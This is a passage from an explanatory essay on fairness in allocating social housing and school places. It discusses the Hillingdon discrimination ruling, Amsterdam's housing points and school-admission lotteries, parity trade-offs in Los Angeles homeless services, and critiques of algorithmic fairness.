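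They claimed *indirect discrimination*, the British counterpart of disparate impact. A rule that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts people who share a characteristic such as race at a particular disadvantage, unless the authority shows that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

In 2018 one High Court judge ruled for the Travellers and another ruled against Gullu. The second judge compared Gullu with someone who had chosen to move to Hillingdon from Yorkshire or France, and saw no discrimination because that person would also have to wait ten years.

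The Court of Appeal heard the cases together in April 2019 and held that this was the wrong comparison. Local Government Lawyer reports that Lord Justice Lewison said courts must compare groups in indirect discrimination cases. Suppose 60% of British applicants have lived in the borough for ten years but only 20% of foreign applicants have. The rule puts foreign applicants at a disadvantage, even though it treats a newcomer from Yorkshire the same as a newcomer from Turkey.

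Hillingdon therefore had to justify the rule. The High Court had accepted that ten years' residence was a rational way to reward people with a long connection to the borough. But the council had not shown that a less severe rule would not have been enough, or that the benefits outweighed the harm. Nearly Legal (2018) reports that the council's own equality assessment had predicted that the rule would mainly harm residents from ethnic minorities. 11KBW's *Allocation Policy* quotes the judge's criticism of the "paucity and inadequacy" of the council's evidence.

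The council also relied on "safety valves" for exceptional hardship, but the Court of Appeal found no evidence that these worked in practice, according to PILA's *UK Court of Appeal finds housing allocation policy indirectly discriminates* (2019). The court ruled that the condition discriminated unlawfully against all three claimants.

In the Travellers' case, the High Court had declared the residence rules unlawful. A declaration does not specify replacement rules, so Hillingdon still had to decide how much weight it could lawfully give to local connection.

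### What the authorities had to prove

New York had to disclose far more than Hillingdon. The plaintiffs obtained a copy of the lottery database, with some fields removed, so they could test the rule on millions of real applications. The parent who sued Gothenburg never got the algorithm. New York tried to keep Beveridge's findings from the public, but had to release his report in July 2019 after a federal court ruling, according to The New York Times' *What the city didn’t want the public to know* (2019). In a rebuttal quoted by WBUR (2019), the city then said that its lotteries overwhelmingly served people of colour, even in majority-white areas. Even if that is true, the reserve could still reduce their chances in those areas.

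But New York never had to prove at trial that the reserve prevented displacement or won consent for new buildings. Much of that case concerned whether the rule harmed a particular group. In Hillingdon, both sides accepted that the rule disadvantaged Travellers, so the court could immediately ask the council for evidence to support its reasons.

In a 2025 British appeal described by Casemine, the court held that a claimant had not produced enough evidence of discrimination to make the council justify its policy. The claimant's evidence about unsuitable temporary accommodation did not show that the council allocated social homes unfairly.

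The New York settlement changed the rule quickly once the parties agreed, but it includes no justification for giving locals 20% of homes, or 15% from 2029. The figures limit the harm to outsiders without settling how strong a claim local residents have. Hillingdon lost more clearly, but the ruling left it freer to try again. It could still defend a shorter residence condition with working exceptions if it had the evidence, whereas New York cannot exceed its limit without the plaintiffs' agreement, even if it finds a good way to measure displacement.

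## Cambridge and Amsterdam: waiting and searching as signs of need in social housing

Hillingdon treated ten years of living in the borough as a claim to a home. Many social landlords treat years on a waiting list the same way, and some also count how hard an applicant has searched, or whether they will accept a home they don't much like. These landlords infer how badly off people are from what they will put up with, instead of asking them in a survey like the one in Los Angeles.

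Inferring need from waiting and searching works if the people in greatest need are also the least choosy, and it spares the landlord from asking applicants about their lives. But how long people wait and how hard they search also depend on things that have little to do with need. One applicant may have been on the list for fifteen years because a parent told them to register at 18. Another may answer every advertisement because they have free evenings and know how the system works.

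### What a choice of waiting list reveals

Some public housing developments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have longer waits than others. *Targeting In-Kind Transfers through Market Design* (Waldinger 2021) uses the city's waiting-list data to estimate what applicants value.

Suppose the wait is one year for one development and four years for another. An applicant who chooses the second must like it enough to spend three more years in their present home. An applicant who chooses the first may prefer it, or may be desperate to move. One choice isn't enough to tell which, so Waldinger fitted a statistical model to the choices of many applicants and used it to simulate other allocation rules.

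The main issue was how much choice to allow. A housing authority can offer each household whichever home is vacant and take households that refuse it off the list. Those that accept tend to have the worst alternatives. If households can choose a development, they get homes that suit them better, but more of the homes go to people who were managing elsewhere and would have refused a random offer.

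Waldinger found that eliminating choice in Cambridge would give more homes to disadvantaged applicants but reduce tenants' welfare by more than 30%, which only a strong preference for redistribution could justify. To accept a 30% loss, a city must value the same benefit, on average, at least about 1.4 times as much (1 ÷ 0.7) when it goes to the people who would get homes if choice were eliminated. In a 2019 draft, Waldinger wrote that many cities used systems that would be suboptimal in Cambridge.

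These estimates assume that applicants knew what they were choosing. Someone who picked a development without knowing how long its waiting list was has revealed little about how badly they need to move.

### Two applicants and one home

Suppose a landlord has two empty flats, one in Mill Street and one in Park Road. One must go to a family that will take either, so only one is left for Tom or Mira. Tom is first on the list. The table shows how well Tom and Mira would live in each place, rated from 0 to 10.

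| | Present home | Mill Street | Park Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Mira | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If the landlord makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of Mill Street, Tom refuses, because he is better off where he is. Mira accepts and goes from 1 to 4. Mill Street therefore goes to the needier person without anyone having to measure need.

If Tom can choose, he takes Park Road and goes from 5 to 9. This is a better match, and the total gain is 4 points instead of 3, but Mira stays where she is.

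The take-it-or-leave-it offer selected Mira only because the landlord happened to offer Mill Street, whereas Tom would have accepted Park Road. It would also have failed if Mira used a wheelchair and the Mill Street flat was up two flights of stairs, since she would have had to refuse the flat however badly she needed a home.

If the landlord can verify that Mira sleeps in a relative's living room, it can put her first and let her choose. She takes Park Road and goes from 1 to 5, which is again a gain of 4 points, but this time for the needier person. Arnosti and Shi (2019) recommend roughly this in *How (Not) to Allocate Affordable Housing*. They argue that cities should give applicants a choice of homes and use observable characteristics to target those most in need, and that this targeting can largely offset the effect of choice on who gets housed.

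### Why a lottery can work like a waiting list

In *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation*, Arnosti and Shi found that separate lotteries for each building, like New York's, lead to the same outcomes as a waiting list on which people lose their priority when they refuse an offer. This holds once everyone has adjusted to the rules.

Someone offered a flat they don't much like knows that if they refuse, they may wait years for another, either because they have to win the lottery again or because they go to the back of the waiting list. They will therefore take the flat if it is better than going on as they are. INFORMS (2019), the professional society that published the study, points out in a short account of it that a family's acceptance often shows only that the flat was better than their current living situation.

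A city can match people to homes better by holding one lottery for all its buildings. People with the best numbers can then wait for a building that suits them, because their numbers will still be good when a flat there becomes vacant. A waiting list that lets people refuse offers without penalty has the same result if taking part is almost no burden.

The drawback is that a good lottery number doesn't indicate need. Arnosti and Shi show that when many applicants have little need, a city has to trade good matches against reaching the worst off. Reaching the worst off can do the most good overall if a few people are in far worse circumstances than the rest, but good matches can do more if nobody's situation is extreme.

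They also found that making it harder to take part achieves nearly the best possible targeting. People with little need don't bother, so more homes go to those who have no good alternative. This is the best theoretical argument for rewarding effort, but it is much weaker if the same task is harder for some people than for others.

### Amsterdam's points

Until January 2023, social landlords in the Amsterdam region gave most of the homes they advertised to whoever had been registered longest. Time since registration is a weak sign of need, since a person can register at 18 and wait in comfort. *Voorstel nieuwe woonruimteverdeling* (2020), a proposal by the region's municipalities and landlords for a new system, compared the old one to a savings scheme in which many people who did not need a social home registered just in case. First-time tenants waited more than ten years. People who suddenly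 needed to move, such as parents after a separation, often could not wait that long but did not qualify as officially urgent cases.

Under the new system, applicants earn four kinds of points. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Technische wijzigingsverordening Huisvestingsverordening Amsterdam 2020* (2023), the city's regulation, sets them as follows:

| Points | How applicants earn them | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
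| Waiting | 1 for each year of registration | None |
| Search | 1 for each month in which they respond to at least four suitable homes | 30 |
| Situation | 1 for each month after the city recognises their circumstances | 12 |
| Starting | 10 at once, for some young people in temporary youth housing | 10 |

Situation points are for parents who live with their children in someone else's home, separated parents without a home of their own, and some people under 35 who live with foster parents or receive support while living with their parents. These points last three years, can be renewed, and count for only half of the homes on offer. Starting points last two and a half years and count only in the applicant's own municipality.

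Applicants lose one search point for each month in which they don't respond to any homes. They also lose one if they turn down or ignore an invitation to a viewing, cancel or fail to attend one, withdraw their interest afterwards, or refuse a home. Anyone who refuses a home or misses a viewing again within two years loses all their search, situation and starting points. Applicants keep their waiting points until they move into a social home.

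A month of searching is therefore worth as much as a year of waiting. Suppose Joke registered 20 years ago and responds only when she sees a flat she loves, so she has 20 points. Samir registered three years ago and has responded to four homes a month for two years, so he has 27. If he also gets the maximum points for living with his children in his brother's flat, he has 39 points for half of the homes.

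But Joke can search too, and once both have 30 search points, she leads Samir by 17 points for ordinary homes and by 5 for those where his situation counts. Search points help him only against people who search less than he does. As more applicants reach the maximum, search points will work more like an entry requirement, and years of registration will again decide much of the ranking.

### Objections from the queue

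In their proposal, the officials expected first-time tenants and active searchers to gain, probably at the expense of people with long registrations who searched less. They also said there would be less room for very selective people. They considered this justified because more homes would go to the households that needed them most.

In summer 2020 the municipalities consulted the public and received 951 responses. According to *Nota van Beantwoording*, their reply to the consultation, the people who took a clear position were split about evenly. No system had majority support in an earlier survey either, with 33% of respondents supporting combined points, 29% registration time and 21% search alone.

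People who had been registered for a long time objected that they would fall behind. WOON (2020), a foundation that advises tenants, argued that reordering the queue interfered with rights people had built up, and that this was acceptable only if everyone could understand the new system. It wanted explanations on paper and in person as well as online.

The objection has some force, because people had planned around the old rule. Someone might have turned down a small flat in 2018, believing their place in the queue was secure. Officials converted registration time into waiting points, so nobody started from zero, but each year of waiting now counted for less relative to the points others could earn. People who had searched hard for years before 2023 got no search points for it.

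Other respondents worried that they would have to keep responding to homes just to have a chance of getting one, that the points invited fraud, and that searching would be stressful for people who needed help. Some asked why logging in was not enough.

The officials made the rules less strict. Applicants would lose a point only after a month with no responses, and could cancel a viewing without losing all their search and situation points. Under the December 2020 proposal, someone who missed one viewing without notice would still have lost all of those points. By 2023, applicants lost one point for a first missed viewing.

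### Who got the homes

PWNR's *Jaarrapportage 2024 Woonruimteverdeling in de regio Amsterdam* (2025), a report from the region's social landlords, covers the second year of the new system. Landlords let 12,851 homes in 2024, 56% of them by points. They assigned most of the rest directly, for example to refugees and people leaving shelters, so some of the people in greatest need did not have to compete on points.

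First-time tenants from the region got 50% of all homes, up from 48% in 2023, and people under 35 got 52%, also up from 48%. But more people were searching. The number who responded to at least one advertisement rose from about 144,000 to 170,000, and the share of them who found an advertised home fell from 4.8% to 4.4%. The changes by age were as follows:

| Age | Found a home, 2023 | Found a home, 2024 |
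|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 23–27 | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 28–34 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 35–44 | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 45–54 | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| 55–64 | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| 65 and over | 16.6% | 15.1% |

People over 65 still have by far the highest success rate, because they have many waiting points and some homes are labelled for older people, but their rate also fell by the most percentage points. As a proportion of 2023 rates, the largest falls were among people aged 45 to 54 and those under 23, at more than a fifth. The rate for people aged 35 to 44 fell by about a sixth. Successful applicants in that group had first responded to a home 8.9 years earlier on average, longer than in any other age group, so it is hard to argue that people of this age had searched too little.

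The results by income are also mixed. In 2024, 3.9% of people with incomes up to €27,725 found a home, compared with 5.8% of those with incomes of €37,626 to €47,699. The gap narrowed from 3.1 percentage points in 2023 to 1.9 in 2024 because the higher-income group's chances fell more than the lower-income group's.

Searching earned successful applicants far more points than their verified circumstances did. They averaged 23.0 points, of which 11.1 were for waiting, 10.7 for searching and 0.7 for circumstances. These are early figures, since nobody could reach 30 search points before mid-2025.

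### Responding to collect points

The officials wrote that they did not want people to respond to homes only to earn points. PWNR does not measure how many people do this, though it notes that active searching has become a more important way to build up points.

The penalties give only partial protection, because they mostly affect people who get an invitation or an offer. The websites show applicants their provisional position for each home. Someone with few points can respond to four popular flats a month, see that they are hundreds of places from the top, and collect a point with almost no risk of having to view a flat.

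Some of the figures are consistent with this. In Ouder-Amstel, a small municipality next to Amsterdam, the number of people who responded to homes rose by 91% in a year, to 41,449. Landlords there let 69 advertised homes. Many of these people may have widened their search because they were willing to move there, as the officials hoped. Either way, applicants put in a lot of effort for few homes. If all 170,000 active applicants responded four times a month, they would send more than 8 million responses a year, or about 1,100 for each advertised home.

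The penalties seem to have changed how people respond to offers. In 2022, landlords had to offer a home 8.7 times on average before someone took it. This fell to 5.1 in 2023 and 3.0 in 2024, which PWNR attributes to the loss of points. Needing fewer offers saves landlords time and fills homes sooner.

A drop in refusals could mean that fewer people respond to homes they don't want, or that more people accept unsuitable homes because they are afraid to refuse. Arnosti and Shi's model predicts the second effect when people lose priority for refusing. To tell the two apart, the landlords would need to know how satisfied new tenants are or how soon they try to move again.

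### When effort is a fair sign of need

Accepting a poor flat is a useful signal of need because the decision depends on how bad the person's present home is. Responding to four advertisements a month is a weaker signal because it takes only a few minutes for someone with a phone and good Dutch, so a comfortable applicant can earn the point as easily as a desperate one. The people who miss out will include some who don't really want to move, but also people who read Dutch badly, are too ill to keep up, or don't know that the points exist. Those difficulties often go with a greater need for a home, so the rule can push people who should have priority down the list.

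Search points still have some use. Unlike the old queue, they distinguish Samir from Joke, at least until she learns to respond every month. A low requirement also excludes fewer people than a demanding one would.

The 2020 proposal anticipated the problem and promised videos, pictograms, leaflets, telephone support and personal help for people with weak language or digital skills or a mild intellectual disability. This support makes the test fairer, but an applicant's rank may then depend on whether they find that help. The regulation also lets officials make exceptions for particular hardship. PWNR breaks down its results by age, income, household size and municipality but not by language or disability, so the results cannot show whether the support worked.

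Situation points measure need more directly, because officials check documents instead of counting clicks. But they cover only a few circumstances. Respondents to the consultation suggested many more, while officials dropped some categories of young people because their situations were hard to verify. Effort is most useful as a signal for people like these, whose need is real but hard to document, provided they can make the effort.

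The region is still working on the rules. Amsterdam's housing regulation will next change on 1 January 2027. WeesperNieuws' *Weesp wil voorrangsregeling sociale huur behouden* (2026) reports on a meeting about the changes in Weesp, which is part of the municipality of Amsterdam. The committee wanted to keep a priority scheme for social homes, and also debated older tenants who want to move and applicants who own a home. Drimble's *Woningzoekenden in Amstelveen kunnen hun ervaringen delen over verdeling sociale huurwoningen* (2026) reports that from 14 August applicants across the region could say whether they find the system clear and fair. Applicants who gave up because they could not follow the rules are probably the least likely to respond.

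## Fairness goals that cannot all be met at once

With better data, Amsterdam's landlords could find out whether search points help the people in greatest need. Other disputes would remain even with perfect data and faultless software, because two reasonable goals can require giving the same place to different people. Amsterdam had such a dispute in 2015 over places at its secondary schools.

### Two students who want to swap

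The city used immediate acceptance until 2014 and switched to deferred acceptance in 2015, according to *Schoolkeuze*, a presentation by van der Klaauw, an economist who studied the change. Schools there may not choose between pupils. A few pupils had priority at particular schools, but otherwise a lottery decided the order of pupils at each school. In 2015, each pupil got a separate lottery number for every school.

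Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 3 prefer A, then B, then C. Student 2 prefers B, then A, then C. The lottery at A puts the students in the order 2, 3, 1, and the lottery at B puts them in the order 1, 2, 3.

1. Students 1 and 3 apply to A, which holds student 3. Student 2 applies to B, which holds her.
2. Student 1 applies to B. She has a better number there than student 2, so B holds her and releases student 2.
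3. Student 2 applies to A. She has a better number there than student 3, so A holds her and releases student 3.
4. Student 3 applies to B, where she has the worst number, and ends up at C.

Student 1 now has a seat at B and student 2 has a seat at A, but each would prefer the other's. If they swap, both get their first choice and student 3 still goes to C. But student 3 then has justified envy, because student 1 has a seat at A with a worse number than hers.

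Gautier, de Haan and colleagues (2015), in *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015*, analysed the placements of 7,510 pupils and found many in this position. Of the 1,949 who had missed their first choice, 739 could have moved to a school they liked better by swapping places with one or more other pupils, including 614 who could have moved to their first choice.

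The association of school boards, OSVO (2015), said it understood why parents asked to swap school places but thought swapping would be unjust. Parents sued and lost. The judge reasoned that swaps would harm pupils higher on the waiting lists, and that allowing swaps that year would make the system unusable in future. The rules had also been clear. *Geen loting, maar aangepaste matching voor middelbare scholen in Amsterdam*, a position paper on the system, reports that the judge understood the reason for banning swaps.

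The argument about waiting lists is the weaker of the two. If student 2 gave up her seat at A, student 3 would be next in line for it. But student 2 will only give it up in exchange for B, so banning the swap does nothing for student 3. Student 3's better number at A is also just luck. She has no reason for going there that the city has chosen to recognise, such as a sister at the school.

The argument about future years is much stronger, because swaps would give families a reason to misreport their preferences. In an example from Gautier and colleagues, student 3 likes C better than B but has the best number at B. If she truthfully lists A, C, B, she goes to C, and students 1 and 2 swap. If she lists B second, she gets B, and student 2 will gladly trade A for it. Families would learn to list popular schools they did not want, because those seats would be the easiest to trade. The city could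 then no longer tell parents that honesty was their best strategy.

### One lottery number or several

Amsterdam could avoid most of these frustrated swaps, and keep the procedure strategy-proof, by giving each pupil a single lottery number for all schools. If nobody has priority, pupils choose in order of their numbers, as Chicago's applicants did in order of their scores. No pupil wants to swap with someone who chose later, because that person's seat was still free when the first pupil chose.

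In the three-student example, a single lottery gives 1.67 students their first choice on average, and separate lotteries give 1.33. With separate lotteries, there is a one-in-six chance that nobody gets their first choice.

The drawback is that a pupil with a bad number has it at every school. With separate lotteries, a pupil who is unlucky at one popular school may be lucky at the next. Gautier and colleagues simulated each method 1,000 times with the lists pupils had submitted:

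| | Separate lotteries | Single lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| One of the top three choices | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| None of the top five choices | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| No school on the list, so placed at random | 0.9% | 1.6% |

A single lottery would have given about 630 more pupils their first choice and left about 80 more without any of their top five. Both effects would have been larger for pupils on the pre-university track, whose preferred schools were the most crowded. The share of these pupils getting their first choice would have risen from 62.1% to 80.5%, and the share placed at random from 0.8% to 2.2%.

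Programming cannot determine whether eight children's first choices justify one child's very bad result. Separate lotteries are better if the worst results matter most, and a single lottery is better for giving as many children as possible the school they want. A compromise is to give each pupil one lottery number for each cluster of similar schools, which would have given 77.7% of pupils their first choice and left 2.1% without a place at any of their top five schools.

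OSVO initially chose a different procedure for 2016, but gave way to the city council in November 2015 and adopted deferred acceptance with a single lottery. *Eerste analyse matching en loting vo Amsterdam 2016*, a 2016 evaluation, examines the cases of 37 pupils who did not get a place in the first year. It also notes that priority now counted only at the school a pupil listed first. A pupil with priority at their second-favourite school therefore had a reason to list it first, as under immediate acceptance.

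Hulsbergen (2016), in *Reducing the role of random numbers in matching algorithms for school admission*, took the quick succession of procedures as a sign that nobody agreed on how to judge them. The evidence for abandoning immediate acceptance is stronger than the evidence for either kind of lottery. De Haan, Gautier and colleagues (2023), in *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice*, combined school records with a survey of Amsterdam pupils' real preferences and found that pupils were better off on average under deferred acceptance, because some made strategic mistakes under the old procedure. Pupils would have done best under the old procedure if everyone had chosen strategically without mistakes, but switching to deferred acceptance achieves more than 90% of that improvement without requiring any skill. Disadvantaged and lower-ability pupils gain the most from the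 switch.

### Asking parents to choose

Amsterdam later tried to protect the pupils with the worst lottery numbers. The procedure document, *Procesomschrijving Kernprocedure Overstap PO VO*, describes a "tail improvement" step that reduces the number of pupils placed at the schools they listed last. Mayesha Tasnim, who wrote a University of Amsterdam thesis on the system, told van den Beukel in *UvA PhD student* (2026) that pupils on the higher tracks who list twelve schools are also guaranteed a place at one of them. If the lottery places such a pupil at none of the twelve, OSVO asks the schools at the top of that pupil's list to create extra places.

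The guarantee brings back gaming. A family that wants only four schools can list them first and fill the other eight lines with popular schools that are likely to be full. If the child misses all twelve, the guarantee may give them a place at one of the four. But the child may also end up at one of the eight. Blogs and videos explain how to do this, and Tasnim calculates that the guarantee would fail if 60% of parents used this strategy. Van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek had already warned OSVO in *Suggesties voor aanpassingen* (2020) that the guarantee made strategic choices possible again.

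Tasnim also tested the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that can minimise the average rank of pupils' placements, where a first choice counts as 1, a second choice as 2 and so on. In her comparison, it got every pupil into one of their top four schools. *The cost of strategy-proofness in school choice* (2022) uses lists from 10,131 applicants to secondary schools in Budapest and calculates that minimising ranks would give pupils an average rank of 1.5, compared with 2.1 under deferred acceptance.

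But a student can manipulate this method by exaggerating how bad the alternatives are. Suppose students 1 and 2 both prefer A, then B, then C, while student 3 prefers C, then B, then A. Student 3 gets C, and the total is the same whether student 1 or student 2 gets A, so each has an even chance of getting it. If student 1 moves B to the bottom of her list, sending her there adds 3 to the total instead of 2, so the algorithm gives her A and sends student 2 to B. The Budapest figures rest on the assumption that families would submit the same lists under a rule that rewards such exaggeration.

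Tasnim doubts that gaming would be so bad in practice. She explained the strategies and their risks to Amsterdam parents, then surveyed them, and found that they were very cautious about using the strategies when their child's future was at stake. She proposes letting parents help decide whether they want a fair procedure with less favourable placements or a more efficient one that some people may game. OSVO says the present system is the best it can offer.

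Asking parents is sensible, since experts can't settle the choice for them. But parents' caution in a survey is weak evidence of how they would behave after years of advice from other families, and Boston's parents became quite skilled at strategy. The burden would also probably be unequal. De Haan and colleagues found that disadvantaged pupils had the most to gain from a procedure that did not require strategy, and their parents may be the least likely to take part in a consultation. No procedure can create seats either, and Van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek put the annual shortage at about 1,000 places.

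### Equal shares or equal results

Housing services face a different conflict, between two ways of treating groups equally. *Allocation parity* means that groups receive homes at equal rates. *Outcome parity* means that groups reach the desired result, such as leaving homelessness, at equal rates.

Suppose a service has 40 homes for two groups of 100 people each. Without one of these homes, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second will leave homelessness. With one, 90% of people in either group will.

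| | First group leaves homelessness | Second group leaves homelessness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 homes for each group | 66% | 50% | 116 people |
| All 40 homes for the second group | 60% | 60% | 120 people |

Equal shares leave a gap of 16 percentage points. To close it, the service must give every home to the second group and none to the first, including to people in the first group who would otherwise stay homeless. If *s* is the share of each group that gets a home, equal shares produce equal results only when

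*60 + 30s = 40 + 50s*

which means that *s* = 1. In this example, the service can achieve both kinds of parity only by housing everyone.

Outcome parity also gets the most people out of homelessness here, because a home raises the second group's chances by 50 points and the first group's by 30. With different numbers, the two goals can conflict. Suppose only 65% of the second group leave homelessness even with a home, perhaps because their homes are in worse areas or they get less support. Giving all 40 homes to this group would then raise its rate only to 50%, so equal results would be impossible. A home would also raise the first group's chances by 30 points but the second group's by only 25, so a service that wanted the most exits would house only the first group, which was already doing better.

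This second case is a concern in Los Angeles, where a committee found that Black clients got supportive housing at rates equal to or higher than those of other groups, but returned to homelessness much more often. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports this finding and cites Jo and colleagues (2023), who show that one policy is very unlikely to achieve both kinds of parity.

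Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who influence Los Angeles's housing rules and showed them a model by Tang and colleagues that assigns each client to a queue for supportive housing, a temporary subsidy or services alone. One version gave racial groups equal rates of receiving supportive housing, and the other gave them equal rates of leaving homelessness. By the model's estimates, each version would get about 300 more people out of homelessness than the historical policy, an increase of 2%, so the choice between them depended on which kind of equality the policymakers preferred.

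They disagreed. One felt better about allocation parity, because outcome parity relied on predictions based on a history in which some groups might have received fewer resources. Another objected to allocation parity because not everyone needs supportive housing.

Both had a point. Outcome parity is closer to the purpose of a housing service, but it relies on estimates of what would have happened to people otherwise. If, in the first example, 55% of the second group would actually have left homelessness without being given a home, giving that group all 40 homes would raise its rate to 69% and leave the first group at 60%. Allocation parity needs only a count of who got a home. Data quality therefore matters a great deal, and several of the policymakers distrusted the data. One complained that nobody tracked whether a placement had worked: "We'll connect someone somewhere and then we'll say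 'Check! Housed.'"

Only two of the 13 had been homeless themselves, so the interviews say little about which kind of parity clients would choose.

### Strict ranking or weighted shares

People in a city can also disagree about how strictly those at the top of a list should come before everyone else. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two simple rules for allocating *B* homes. Both divide applicants into categories, with *nᵢ* people in category *i*.

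Under strict ranking, the city serves the first category completely before it moves to the second. If the homes run out partway through a category, everyone in it has the same chance. A person in category *i* gets a home with probability

- 1, if *n₁ + … + nᵢ ≤ B*
- *(B − n₁ − … − nᵢ₋₁) ÷ nᵢ*, if the homes run out within category *i*
- 0, if they run out before it.

Under weighted shares, each category has a weight *wᵢ* and gets that proportion of the homes. The probability is

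*min(1, wᵢB ÷ (nᵢW))*

where *W* is the sum of all the weights.

Suppose a city has 100 homeless families and 100 homeless single adults, and it favours families. Of 100 refugee households, 80 are families. Of 100 other households, 20 are. The city does not consider refugee status, but refugees do better under either rule because more of them are families. The table compares strict ranking with weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults:

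| Homes | Strict ranking: refugees | Strict ranking: others | Ratio | Weighted shares: refugees | Weighted shares: others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 88% | 52% | 1.7 | 86.8% | 53.2% | 1.6 |
| 120 | 84% | 36% | 2.3 | 74.4% | 45.6% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 62% | 38% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 16% | 4% | 4.0 | 12.4% | 7.6% | 1.6 |

Under strict ranking, refugees are 1.7 times as likely as others to get a home when homes are more plentiful, and four times as likely when they are scarce. Under weighted shares, the ratio stays the same. An official who looks only at percentage points could miss this, because the gap under strict ranking shrinks from 36 points with 140 homes to 12 points with 20. Moon and Guha argue that applicants may be more aware of the ratio, because they compare their chances with other people's.

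They show that the ratio can become extremely large, but only when one group is almost absent from the top category. Once there are too few homes even for that category, more scarcity does not change the ratio, as the last two rows show. In their example, which uses shelter data from a large North American city, the effect is modest. If 5% of people get housing, refugees are 26% more likely than others to get it under strict ranking and 13% more likely under weighted shares. They chose the weights arbitrarily and did not ask homeless people whether they think in ratios.

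Weighted shares also protect people in lower categories when the categories above them grow. If there are 120 homes and 20 more families arrive, the number that strict ranking leaves for single adults falls from 20 to zero. With weighted shares, single adults still get 36.

With only 20 homes available, weighted shares give six to single adults while 86 families are still waiting. If the city is right that families are worse off, it has passed over people with stronger claims in order to reduce a gap between the two groups that its own policy justifies. Strict ranking makes more sense when the categories reflect large, well-measured differences in need, as in an emergency room, and weighted shares when the categories are crude or the city owes something to everyone in them.

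### The most vulnerable or those who gain most

The rules above assume that the city knows whom it wants to help most. Los Angeles used its survey, and Allegheny County its score, mainly to find people at high risk. In *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes*, Kube, Das and Fowler (2019) instead predict how families would fare with different kinds of help, and allocate it to reduce the number who become homeless again.

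Suppose a county has one supportive home and one temporary subsidy for two people. Their chances of becoming homeless again are as follows:

| | With the subsidy | With the home |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 80% | 60% |
| Paul | 50% | 10% |

Nora is more vulnerable than Paul whichever she gets. If she gets the home and Paul the subsidy, the expected number of returns is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. If Paul gets the home and Nora the subsidy, it is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. As with Rosa and Lee in the Allegheny County example, the person in less danger gains more.

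Having two kinds of help softens the conflict because everyone gets something, but the county must still choose who gets the home. It would lower Nora's risk by 20 points and Paul's by 40, so a county that gives it to Nora is treating each point of her risk as worth at least two of Paul's. The choice depends on whether officials accept that weighting. Stating the weighting does not settle the choice, but it lets officials check whether they weigh need consistently across cases.

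Johnston and colleagues also mention a 2018 proposal by Toros and Flaming to give the most support to people who will cost public services the most, so that the savings can pay for helping others. This goal might favour Nora, Paul or neither of them, depending on how often each uses a hospital or goes to jail.

### Drawing lots between close cases

Sometimes two claims are so close that choosing the higher score is hard to defend. If two people have predicted risks of 71% and 69%, the difference is probably much smaller than the model's error. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that a fair allocation often needs some randomness to take account of everyone who has a claim.

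In the example, even if both predictions are exactly right, a coin toss gives the home to someone whose risk is on average only one point below the highest. It also gives the lower-scoring applicant a real chance, whereas a strict ranking would turn them down every time the same two scores came up. And it reduces the reward for gaming the score, since one extra point no longer guarantees a place ahead of another applicant.

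The county would still have to define a close case. If it draws lots among everyone within five points of the cutoff, someone six points below has no chance, and a small scoring error there matters as much as it did at the old cutoff. A weighted lottery avoids this by making each person's chance rise gradually with their score. But it will sometimes give a home to someone at low risk while someone at very high risk goes without. Moon and Guha note that ignoring priorities may be ethically or politically infeasible when some people have much more acute needs. Lotteries therefore seem best suited to the middle of a list, after the clearest cases have homes.

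Like Amsterdam, the county must also decide how many lotteries to hold. If every housing programme uses the same score, a person whose records produce too low a score will be near the bottom of every list, much like a pupil whose one bad lottery number applies at every school. Separate draws would spread the losses more evenly, but more people might end up in homes that suited someone else better.

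### Whether an algorithm can be fair at all

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the organisation, its staff and the society around them. He thinks it is largely a mistake to treat fairness as something a designer can build into a rule, as all of these comparisons do. Statistics about the algorithm alone reveal little about what happens to people.

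One of his examples is COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Even if it treated Black and white defendants alike, whether the state should jail people for crimes they might commit would still be a serious question. Equal error rates would not give a defendant a way to challenge the score either. Similarly, a fairer ranking would not have helped parents in Gothenburg obtain the code.

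A score's effect also depends on how staff respond to it. In Kentucky, a risk score for defendants benefited white people more than Black people, a disparity that an audit of the score alone would not have revealed. The main cause was that judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within the same county, release increased by similar amounts for both groups.

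Narayanan also doubts that officials can state their values before they see concrete policies. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that people find out how much they value one thing against another by choosing between particular options. Few officials could say in the abstract how many points of Paul's risk equal one point of Nora's. But algorithms need such numbers in advance, and the technical staff who often supply them have no authority to do so.

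Narayanan also questions the fixed budget. Suppose 60 of a county's 100 homes go to people in the greatest need, and a better model would raise this to 66. If the county could instead add 12 homes for what the model would cost, about 67 homes would go to people in the greatest need, and about five more than before would go to people with lesser needs. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, expanding access does more good than improving predictions.

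This objection is right about where many of the largest improvements will come from. More seats at Amsterdam's popular schools would help more children than a better lottery, and better support after people move in might narrow the racial gap in Los Angeles more than a new way of allocating homes. But these reforms take years, and in the meantime a school must decide which child gets its last seat. Even an organisation with an excellent appeals process needs a rule for such decisions, because an appeal may show that two applicants both have a good claim to the only available home.

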